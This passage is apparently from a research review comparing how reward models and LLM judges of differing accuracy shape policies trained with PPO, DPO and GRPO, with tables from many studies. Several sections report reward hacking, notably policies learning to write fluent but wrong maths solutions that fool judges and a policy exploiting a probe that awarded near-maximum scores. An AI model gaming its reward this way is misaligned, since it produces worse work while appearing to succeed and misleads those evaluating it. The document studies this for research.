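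Of the seven measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from human preferences, accuracy best predicted the Arena score. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models against one another barely predicted it. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weakest categories of prompts instead of its average accuracy. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation fits policy gradient better than DPO, where a weak area just produces bad training pairs. One exception to the overall pattern is InternLM2-7B-Reward, which ranked working code above faulty code only 44% of the time but trained the third-best policy.

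The two Athene models, which some of the same researchers helped build, strongly influence the result. For the figures in the table, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 with all nine reward models and 0.28 without those two.

### PPO results level off

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that better reward models didn't necessarily produce better policies. They trained four reward models, in two sizes, on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of preference data, then used each to train the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.8 on their full set of tests and scored 46.0 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

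| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score, although all four policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other. The larger reward models were clearly better at best-of-16, but only one of them produced a better policy than the smallest and least accurate reward model did. Most of that policy's advantage came from mathematics.

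The choice of training prompts may have hidden some of the difference between reward models. These runs used general prompts from UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training questions instead, the 70B reward models did much better, and the best policy reached 62 on GSM8K. The average also includes factual knowledge, which hardly changed under any of the 14 preference datasets they tried with DPO. Including tasks that preference training can't improve makes reward models look more alike.

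Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau with 17 reward models of their own. They used each one to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged each resulting model's scores over nine tasks. Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models scored 60.3, and the best PPO run scored 60.7.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
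|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The last two columns use different tasks, so their values aren't comparable with each other.

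In the first row, benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. The benchmark questions have four answers each, so if errors were independent, those scores would correspond to ranking about 79% to 88% of pairs correctly. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.5.

Accuracy matters below the plateau. Malik and colleagues made the poor reward models in the second row by swapping chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The model that scored 41.4 produced a little over a third of the usual improvement. The model that scored 22.1, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, left the policy where it started. The model that scored 6.1 had learned to score bad answers above good ones, and the policy's score fell to 38.0.

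Some of the flatness may come from how the results were measured. Each result comes from the best checkpoint across various training settings, which hides any reward hacking later in the run and any differences in how much tuning a reward model needs. With only one result per reward model, it is hard to know whether a difference of 1.2 points is more than chance.

### Reward models built from a different base model

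The three reward models in the third row started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the others started from Tulu 3 8B SFT or a later version of it. These three scored highest on RewardBench 2 and were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's own answers. But when Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with them, the results were among the worst, and one of the three reward models produced a gain of only 0.4 points. The two model families are closely related, since both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer.

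A mismatch in prompts did less harm. Malik and colleagues trained the two reward models in the last row from the Tulu policy itself, but only on Skywork's preference data, while the PPO prompts came from Tulu's preference data. These reward models still raised the policy's score by 2.9 and 4.4 points, compared with about 6 for the matched reward models.

It isn't clear why a different base model did so much harm. The reward models may have ranked the policy's answers correctly but with very small gaps between the scores. That would work well for best-of-N but, as Razin and colleagues proved, would slow policy gradient. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 has the same effect on the best attainable policy as making the scores about 1.5 times larger. Doing so didn't close the performance gap, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

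Another possibility is that the reward models scored the policy's initial answers accurately but not the answers it learned to write during training. This would have had to happen early in training, because Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run. They also found that reward models tend to score answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, but they didn't test whether this preference caused the poor PPO results.

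This part of the experiment involved only three reward models and one policy, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Razin and colleagues successfully trained both Pythia and Llama policies with a reward model built from Google's Gemma. But the result supports their argument that the best reward model depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model as it is.

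### One correlation for all 17 reward models

The plateau and the mismatch together explain why higher benchmark scores don't go with better PPO results overall. PPO results hardly vary among the nine matched reward models, so there is little variation for the benchmark to predict, and the correlation is −0.26. The five mismatched models have high benchmark scores but give lower PPO results, and including them changes the correlation to −0.72. For the same 14 models, however, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is 0.65.

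Including the three deliberately poor reward models raises the Pearson correlation to 0.72 across all 17. This apparent support for the benchmark comes almost entirely from the single worst reward model, and without it the correlation falls to 0.21. Spearman's correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is −0.04 for all 17.

RewardBench 2 is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but it did not help to choose among the good ones for PPO. A different benchmark probably wouldn't have helped either. For these 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with all of these benchmarks.

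Developers report that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls RewardBench a useful proxy, but notes that higher scores didn't always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. It also reports that training was more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, which was prone to reward hacking. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that reward model benchmarks do not accurately predict the quality of the policies trained with those models.

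### Benchmarks that match the task

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) provides the best evidence that reward model accuracy can predict the results of policy gradient training. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy that Malik and colleagues used, with GRPO and each of 17 reward models. They then compared the trained models' results with the reward models' accuracy on CARE, their own benchmark of cultural awareness, and on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. Accuracy on CARE explained more than 60% of the variation in the results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%.

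The trained policies were the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from the benchmarks. There was a strong correlation even though the 17 reward models came from various base models. Accuracy can therefore predict the results of policy gradient training when the test questions resemble the task.

Even a matching benchmark may predict training results only weakly. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each item has two answers of similar general quality, but only one meets that user's wishes. They used six reward models to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO and no KL penalty. A larger language model then judged the policy's answers against a rubric for each user. Accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-16.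 For two older benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations with the PPO results were only 0.03 and 0.14.

The low figure is largely due to one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward. Its average accuracy of 54% was the lowest of the six, but it raised the policy's score from 0.14 to 0.33, almost as much as the most accurate one did. Without it, the correlation with PPO results would be 0.90. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, training with this same reward model produced the best version of one policy and badly damaged two others.

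The PPO runs may also have been unstable. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. The reward model was more accurate on the society questions (72% versus 67%), so its accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

### Why the correlations vary so much

A correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ in accuracy. Suppose benchmark score and outcome have a correlation of $r$ across a broad group, and a researcher then studies a subset whose scores have only a fraction $u$ of the original standard deviation. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation becomes

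$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

If the spread of accuracies shrinks to a quarter of its original size, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.40, even though an extra point of accuracy still predicts the same improvement in the trained policy. *R-Align* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and the quality of the trained policies, for judges whose accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%.

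This may also help explain why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores. They had picked popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in score may have reflected how closely developers had fitted their models to that benchmark. Developers, though, usually choose between several good reward models, so the low correlation in a narrow range is often the relevant one for them.

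The number of reward models in a study also affects how precise its results are. Most studies train only a few policies because each one takes a lot of compute. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of reward models in each study.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
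| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | GRPO | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 (at 0.77) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the reward models as independent, although many share a base model or training data. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and prompt categories on the same nine policies, so the strongest correlation will be partly due to chance.

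Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per subject. That many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models. Swapping two adjacent models in the ranking can change Spearman's correlation by as much as 0.29, which is more than the gap under PPO between their benchmark and the better of the two benchmarks they compared it with.

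How well benchmark accuracy predicts a trained model's quality can also depend on how that quality is measured. Human voters partly reward style, and when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for it, accuracy on human preferences became a slightly weaker predictor, while accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted as well as before. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept improving results on AlpacaEval, a chat test graded by a language model, but lowered them on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Further training with the same reward model can therefore look useful on one test and look like reward hacking on another.

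## Training runs that differ only in the judge

Most of the experiments so far compared scalar reward models. Several groups have now compared judges in a similar way, keeping the starting policy, prompts and training algorithm fixed. Training with the more accurate judge produced a better policy in some of these comparisons and a much worse one in others.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* describes two PPO runs that started from the same policy, Qwen3-8B. One used Qwen3-14B as the judge, and the other used RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging. The two judges were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

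| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Human preferences (Frick and colleagues) | 65.2% | 65.1% |

During training, the judge compared each of the policy's answers with one that a third model had written in advance. The reward was 1 if the judge preferred the policy's answer and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the prewritten one also received −1, so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by padding its answers.

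The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. The researchers report no repeat runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but the judges' benchmark scores did not predict it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

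The researchers' explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one answer is sympathetic while the other is cold. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. This counts as a success on a benchmark, but in training the policy can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a bad answer.

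The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict, drawing on human annotators' comments where these existed. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive factors. The reasons were wrong in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 37% on RewardBench 2 and 62% on the human preference data. For Qwen3-14B, the shares were 40%, 20% and 37%.

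These percentages probably overstate how often a verdict was lucky, because the check also fails explanations that are too vague, and two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. A judge's written explanation may also not reveal what determined its verdict. When people repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, they mostly agreed with Gemini (an F1 score of 0.90).

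The researchers then trained two versions of a judge, rewarding one for every correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts whose reasons a second model also approved. They used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which had averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
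| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The two trained 8B judges provide the best evidence for the explanation. Their accuracies differed by less than a point on all three benchmarks, but the judge trained on reasons produced a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. That policy did better on six of the eight tests but scored more than 3 points lower on each of the other two. Training on verdicts alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% without improving the policy.

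All of the best policy's improvement over the starting point came from three conversation tests, where its average score rose from 47 to 70. Its average on the four mathematics, science and coding tests fell from 64.2 to 63.4.

The researchers also report that, on HelpSteer3, the share of comparisons with both the right verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with the policy's average, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. These figures cover seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, whose collapsed run accounts for most of the gap. For the six judges in the table, the correlation is 0.90 for verdicts with the right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy therefore predicted the results of the ordinary runs fairly well but did not predict the collapse.

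In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on a similar principle. They began with 12,000 comparisons for which people had explained their preferences, and trained a second model to list the points a good explanation should cover. The judge then earned extra reward for covering those points correctly, including on 48,000 further comparisons without human explanations. Li and colleagues built four judges from the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and used each to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO for 100 steps.

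| How the judge was trained | Judge's average on seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Policy before training) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Consistency with human explanations | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Similarity to human explanations | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

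On all three tests, the best judge trained the best policy and the worst judge the worst. The other two judges were within 0.3 points of each other and trained similar policies. This fits the view that a more accurate judge trains a better policy, but the EnGRICH method also improved the judge's explanations, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The differences are also modest. On IFEval, which checks instruction following by rule, the EnGRICH policy followed the instructions on 16 more of the 541 prompts than the next best trained policy did.

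### When a small judge trains the better policy

A bigger judge can also be a less accurate one, depending on how developers get the verdict out of it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of marking answers to science questions against rubrics. A generative judge writes a yes or no for each criterion. A probe uses the same kind of language model but doesn't ask it to write anything. A small linear classifier instead reads the model's internal state after it has processed the question, the answer and one criterion, and estimates the probability $p_j$ that the answer meets criterion $j$. The reward is the weighted average

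$$R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

where $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a generative judge, $p_j$ is simply 1 or 0.

Xie and colleagues trained the probes on verdicts from GPT-4o, then used each judge to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4o also graded the trained policies on 100 held-out questions. The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of science answers, measured by macro-F1, which weights satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equally.

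| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7B probe trained a better policy than the 8B generative judge, but the intervals for the two policies overlap a lot, so the difference could be chance. The 8B judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time for judging. The policy results match the judges' accuracy on these science answers, where the probe was much more accurate. On a second, more general set of answers, the 8B judge was slightly ahead, at 0.888 against 0.875.

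Among the probes, agreement with GPT-4o rose steadily with size, but, more surprisingly, the most accurate probe produced the worst policy. The intervals for the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes barely overlap, though they reflect only the choice of test questions. They don't include variation between training runs, because each judge was used to train only one policy.

To explain this, Xie and colleagues looked at the rewards at a late checkpoint in three of the runs. They had 32 answers for each judge, in eight groups of four.

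| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave almost every answer the maximum score, so GRPO had hardly any differences in score to learn from. A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail to distinguish between the answers a particular policy writes, as Razin and colleagues' theorems would suggest.

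Eight groups is a small sample, and all come from the end of training, so the identical scores may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge will also get full marks every time. GPT-4o gave this policy an average of only 0.506 on the held-out questions and gave one garbled answer zero, which looks like reward hacking. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would have enlarged even these tiny differences. If the differences were mostly noise, the policy would have kept changing in random directions.

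Spread alone can't explain the results either. The generative judge's scores varied three times as much as the 1.7B probe's, but the policy trained with it scored lower. Xie and colleagues don't report the spread for the 0.6B and 4B probes, which would have helped test their explanation.

GPT-4o's double role is another reason for caution, because a policy trained with a probe may have learned the specific grading preferences of the model that then evaluated it. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, a person preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe on 72 and the untrained policy on 6. This confirms that training improved the policy, but nobody made the same comparison between policies trained with different judges.

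### When the choice of judge hardly matters

A good rubric may leave the judge little to decide. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics that contain the facts the judge needs. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A criterion that asks only for "a scientifically accurate explanation" would leave the judge to work out the right explanation.

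They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy with three different judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the judges, graded the results.

| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
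| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three trained policies scored within 2 points of one another on all three tests, and the one trained with the smallest judge scored highest on two of them. Claude's grading doesn't seem to have favoured the policy trained with Claude as the judge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable use of the rubric matters more than a judge's general ability. Their experiment doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because they didn't measure the accuracy of the 32B judge, and with such explicit rubrics it may have been as accurate as the other two. On 100 criteria, Qwen3-235B agreed with human annotators on 83 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 81. Qwen was lenient, wrongly accepting 16 answers and wrongly rejecting 1, while Claude was strict, wrongly accepting 1 and wrongly rejecting 18. The policies trained with these two judges were about equally good.

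Changes to the training data made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues normally kept only prompts on which the starting policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Without this filter, the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell by 6.8 points, with an earlier Claude model grading those runs. The filter removes the prompts with the least reward variance, among others.

### Judges with no reference answer

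The judge's task is much harder when it has neither a rubric nor a reference answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge was shown a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "Yes". Since the problems have known answers, Wang could also measure each policy's true accuracy.

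Wang trained 12 of the 16 combinations in a grid of two policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and eight judges (0.6 to 8 billion), using GRPO with two to four random seeds for each. The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy, which solved 33% of 200 held-out problems before training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. It is a form of pairwise accuracy in which the two solutions can be for different problems.

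| Judge | AUC before training | Solutions the judge accepts, before and after | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

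With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, approval rose from 57% to 91% while the share of problems solved fell from 33% to 25%. The policy had learned to write wrong solutions that looked right, usually fluent ones with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. In all 12 combinations, the share of problems solved, averaged over seeds, never rose by more than 4 percentage points, which is about the margin of error for 200 problems.

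These figures are for greedy answers, in which the policy always chooses its most likely next token. Accuracy on the randomly sampled training answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, so a developer watching only those would have seen apparent progress. Wang compared both kinds of answer on the held-out problems after 50 steps with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The smaller policy's sampled answers had improved by 13 points but its greedy answers by only 0.4, so it had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

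Some of the lack of progress was not due to the judges. Wang repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers. The larger policy's greedy accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points was within the margin of error. For the smaller policy, then, the best judge did about as well as a perfect judge would have.

In this experiment, judge accuracy strongly predicts how much damage training does. In the table, the judges' AUC and the final share of problems solved have a Spearman correlation of 0.93. For the larger policy, the five judges rank in the same order on both measures, from an AUC of 0.68 and 43% of problems solved to an AUC of 0.87 and 61%. The relationship is probably this strong partly because Wang measured AUC on the policy's own solutions and because the judges' accuracies varied widely. The judges compared in *R-Align* were much closer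 in accuracy.

### What sets the pace of hacking

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on the judge's lead over the policy. To measure hacking, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training, and tracked the share of wrong solutions above that threshold (FPR, the false-positive rate). The fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

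where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong solution.

The policies tended to fool better judges less often. The fooled fraction late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less. Across families, size alone was a poor predictor. With the smaller policy, the fooled fraction reached 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B.

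It is less clear what determines the speed of hacking. Wang had chosen two pairs of combinations in advance to test whether hacking is slower when the judge has a larger lead over the policy, and both pairs contradicted this. In one pair, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps with the 3B judge and 45 with the 7B judge. Across all 12 combinations, neither the lead nor AUC had a correlation with speed that was clearly different from zero.

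The grid also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy they train, which may become the more important case as models improve. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

### How much identical runs differ

Wang's repeated runs suggest how far to trust the other experiments, which report a single result for each judge. Four runs with the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge differed only in their random seed. In three of them, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after 51, 88 and 90 steps, and in the fourth it had not reached 0.5 after 150 steps. In two runs of the smaller policy with correct answers as the reward, one gained 5.2 points and the other lost 0.8.

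The other comparisons use different tests and policies, so these figures don't transfer to them exactly, but gaps of about 2 points between policies, as in *R-Align*'s table and the QUBRIC comparison, could easily come from the seed. The collapse with RRM-32B and the 0.137 gap between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes are harder to explain this way, though a single unstable run could produce either.

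Language models graded many of the results, so some of the gains may also reflect biases that the training judge and the grader share. Results on tests with checkable answers were more mixed. The policy that Xie and colleagues trained with the 1.7B probe improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The main QUBRIC policy improved from 64.5% to 68.8% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, but fell from 84.0% to 82.3% on IFEval.

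## Training runs that differ only in the number of reward grades

Replacing one judge with another changes more than the number of grades. Changing only the scale, while keeping the judge, policy and prompts the same, tests more directly how finely a reward must grade answers. In the experiments that do this, finer scales usually make little difference. Some have larger effects, for better or worse, but each of these has a plausible explanation other than the number of grades.

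### Ties in a group of eight answers

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a judge marks each one true or false on five equally weighted criteria. Six answers meet four criteria and score 0.8, one meets three and scores 0.6, and one meets none and scores 0. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use these eight rewards to illustrate two measures. The tie rate is the share of pairs with identical rewards, here 15 of 28, or 54%. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so this group doesn't count toward it.

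GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the next and −2.56 for the worst. This trains the policy to avoid the worst answer, but not to prefer the best of the six.

If the judge instead rates each criterion from 0 to 10, the six answers might score 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. They are then no longer tied, and their advantages range from +0.24 to +0.70. The policy learns to prefer the better answers if the gaps reflect quality, but favours some of the six at random if the gaps are noise. Such noise does limited harm in this group because all six answers still become more likely.

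Noise does more damage in a group whose ratings would otherwise be identical, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. If noise scatters the ratings of eight equally good answers between 0.74 and 0.86, their advantages can be as large as ±1.6. A coarse scale can filter out such noise, since a judge whose ratings vary between 7 and 9 out of 10 may return "true" every time. This doesn't work for borderline answers, where the same variation changes the verdict.

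Extra grades also bring diminishing returns, even with a perfect judge. If the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution and each grade covers an equal share of them, the correlation between grade and quality is 0.80 with two grades, 0.93 with four and 0.96 with eight.

### True/false verdicts and ratings from 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, where each question had its own rubric. The weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and the stronger one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, both assessed one criterion at a time. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two medical tests (HealthBench and RaR-Medicine) and two scientific ones (ResearchQA and RaR-Science). The table shows the average score and standard deviation over repeated runs.

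| Policy and judge | Verdicts | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | True/false | 0.140 ± 0.006 | 0.266 ± 0.004 | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.302 ± 0.003 |
| | 0–10 | 0.139 ± 0.007 | 0.255 ± 0.014 | 0.400 ± 0.071 | 0.333 ± 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | True/false | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.334 ± 0.006 |
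| | 0–10 | 0.164 ± 0.003 | 0.285 ± 0.006 | 0.402 ± 0.028 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | True/false | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.516 ± 0.005 |
| | 0–10 | 0.252 ± 0.008 | 0.315 ± 0.004 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | True/false | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.522 ± 0.007 |
| | 0–10 | 0.269 ± 0.003 | 0.326 ± 0.005 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

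Ratings gave the higher average in 10 of the 16 comparisons, seven of eight with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. The average gain from ratings was 0.011 with the stronger judge and 0.0035 with the weaker one. Only five of the differences are larger than both standard deviations, four in favour of ratings and one in favour of true/false verdicts. The 16 comparisons aren't independent, because each policy was scored on two tests. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of the four tests, but these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and are reported without a margin of error.

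Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. But with true/false verdicts on many criteria, the judges already tied only 26% to 38% of pairs and gave every answer the same reward in only 3% to 8% of groups. A single pass/fail mark would tie at least 43% of the pairs in any group of eight. The experiment therefore compares a fairly fine reward with a very fine one, so its results are weaker evidence about rewards that only mark answers right or wrong.

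Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on a fixed set of answers with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With ratings, the stronger judge was less accurate in all four cases, although the policies trained with it mostly improved. The weaker judge was more accurate in three of four cases, but the policies trained with it did not consistently improve.

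This looks like good evidence that accuracy and usefulness can diverge, but the two accuracies don't measure quite the same thing. A rating that misses the reference by one point counts as 90% right, while a wrong true/false verdict gets no credit. The same problem affects the finding that ratings were more stable when the researchers repeated a judgement, because a rating that moves by one point counts as 90% agreement and a reversed verdict counts as none.

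### Verdict first or explanation first

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its true/false verdict before or after its explanation. With the weaker judge, this order mattered more than the number of grades. Putting the verdict first gave better results in all eight comparisons, by 0.018 on average, and six of the differences were larger than both standard deviations. With the stronger judge, the average difference was less than 0.001. Only one difference was larger than both standard deviations, and in that comparison putting the explanation first gave better results.

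They suggest that a weak judge writes a faulty explanation and then follows it to the wrong verdict. The verdict-first order had the best or joint best average in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including against judges that gave no explanation.

With the weaker judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties and more uniform groups for both policies in both subjects. For Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, for example, the tie rate rose from 38% to 46% and the uniformity rate from 8% to 14%. The policies trained with these rewards were still better, so some of the distinctions in the explanation-first rewards were probably noise. A low tie rate is therefore not a reliable sign of a good reward.

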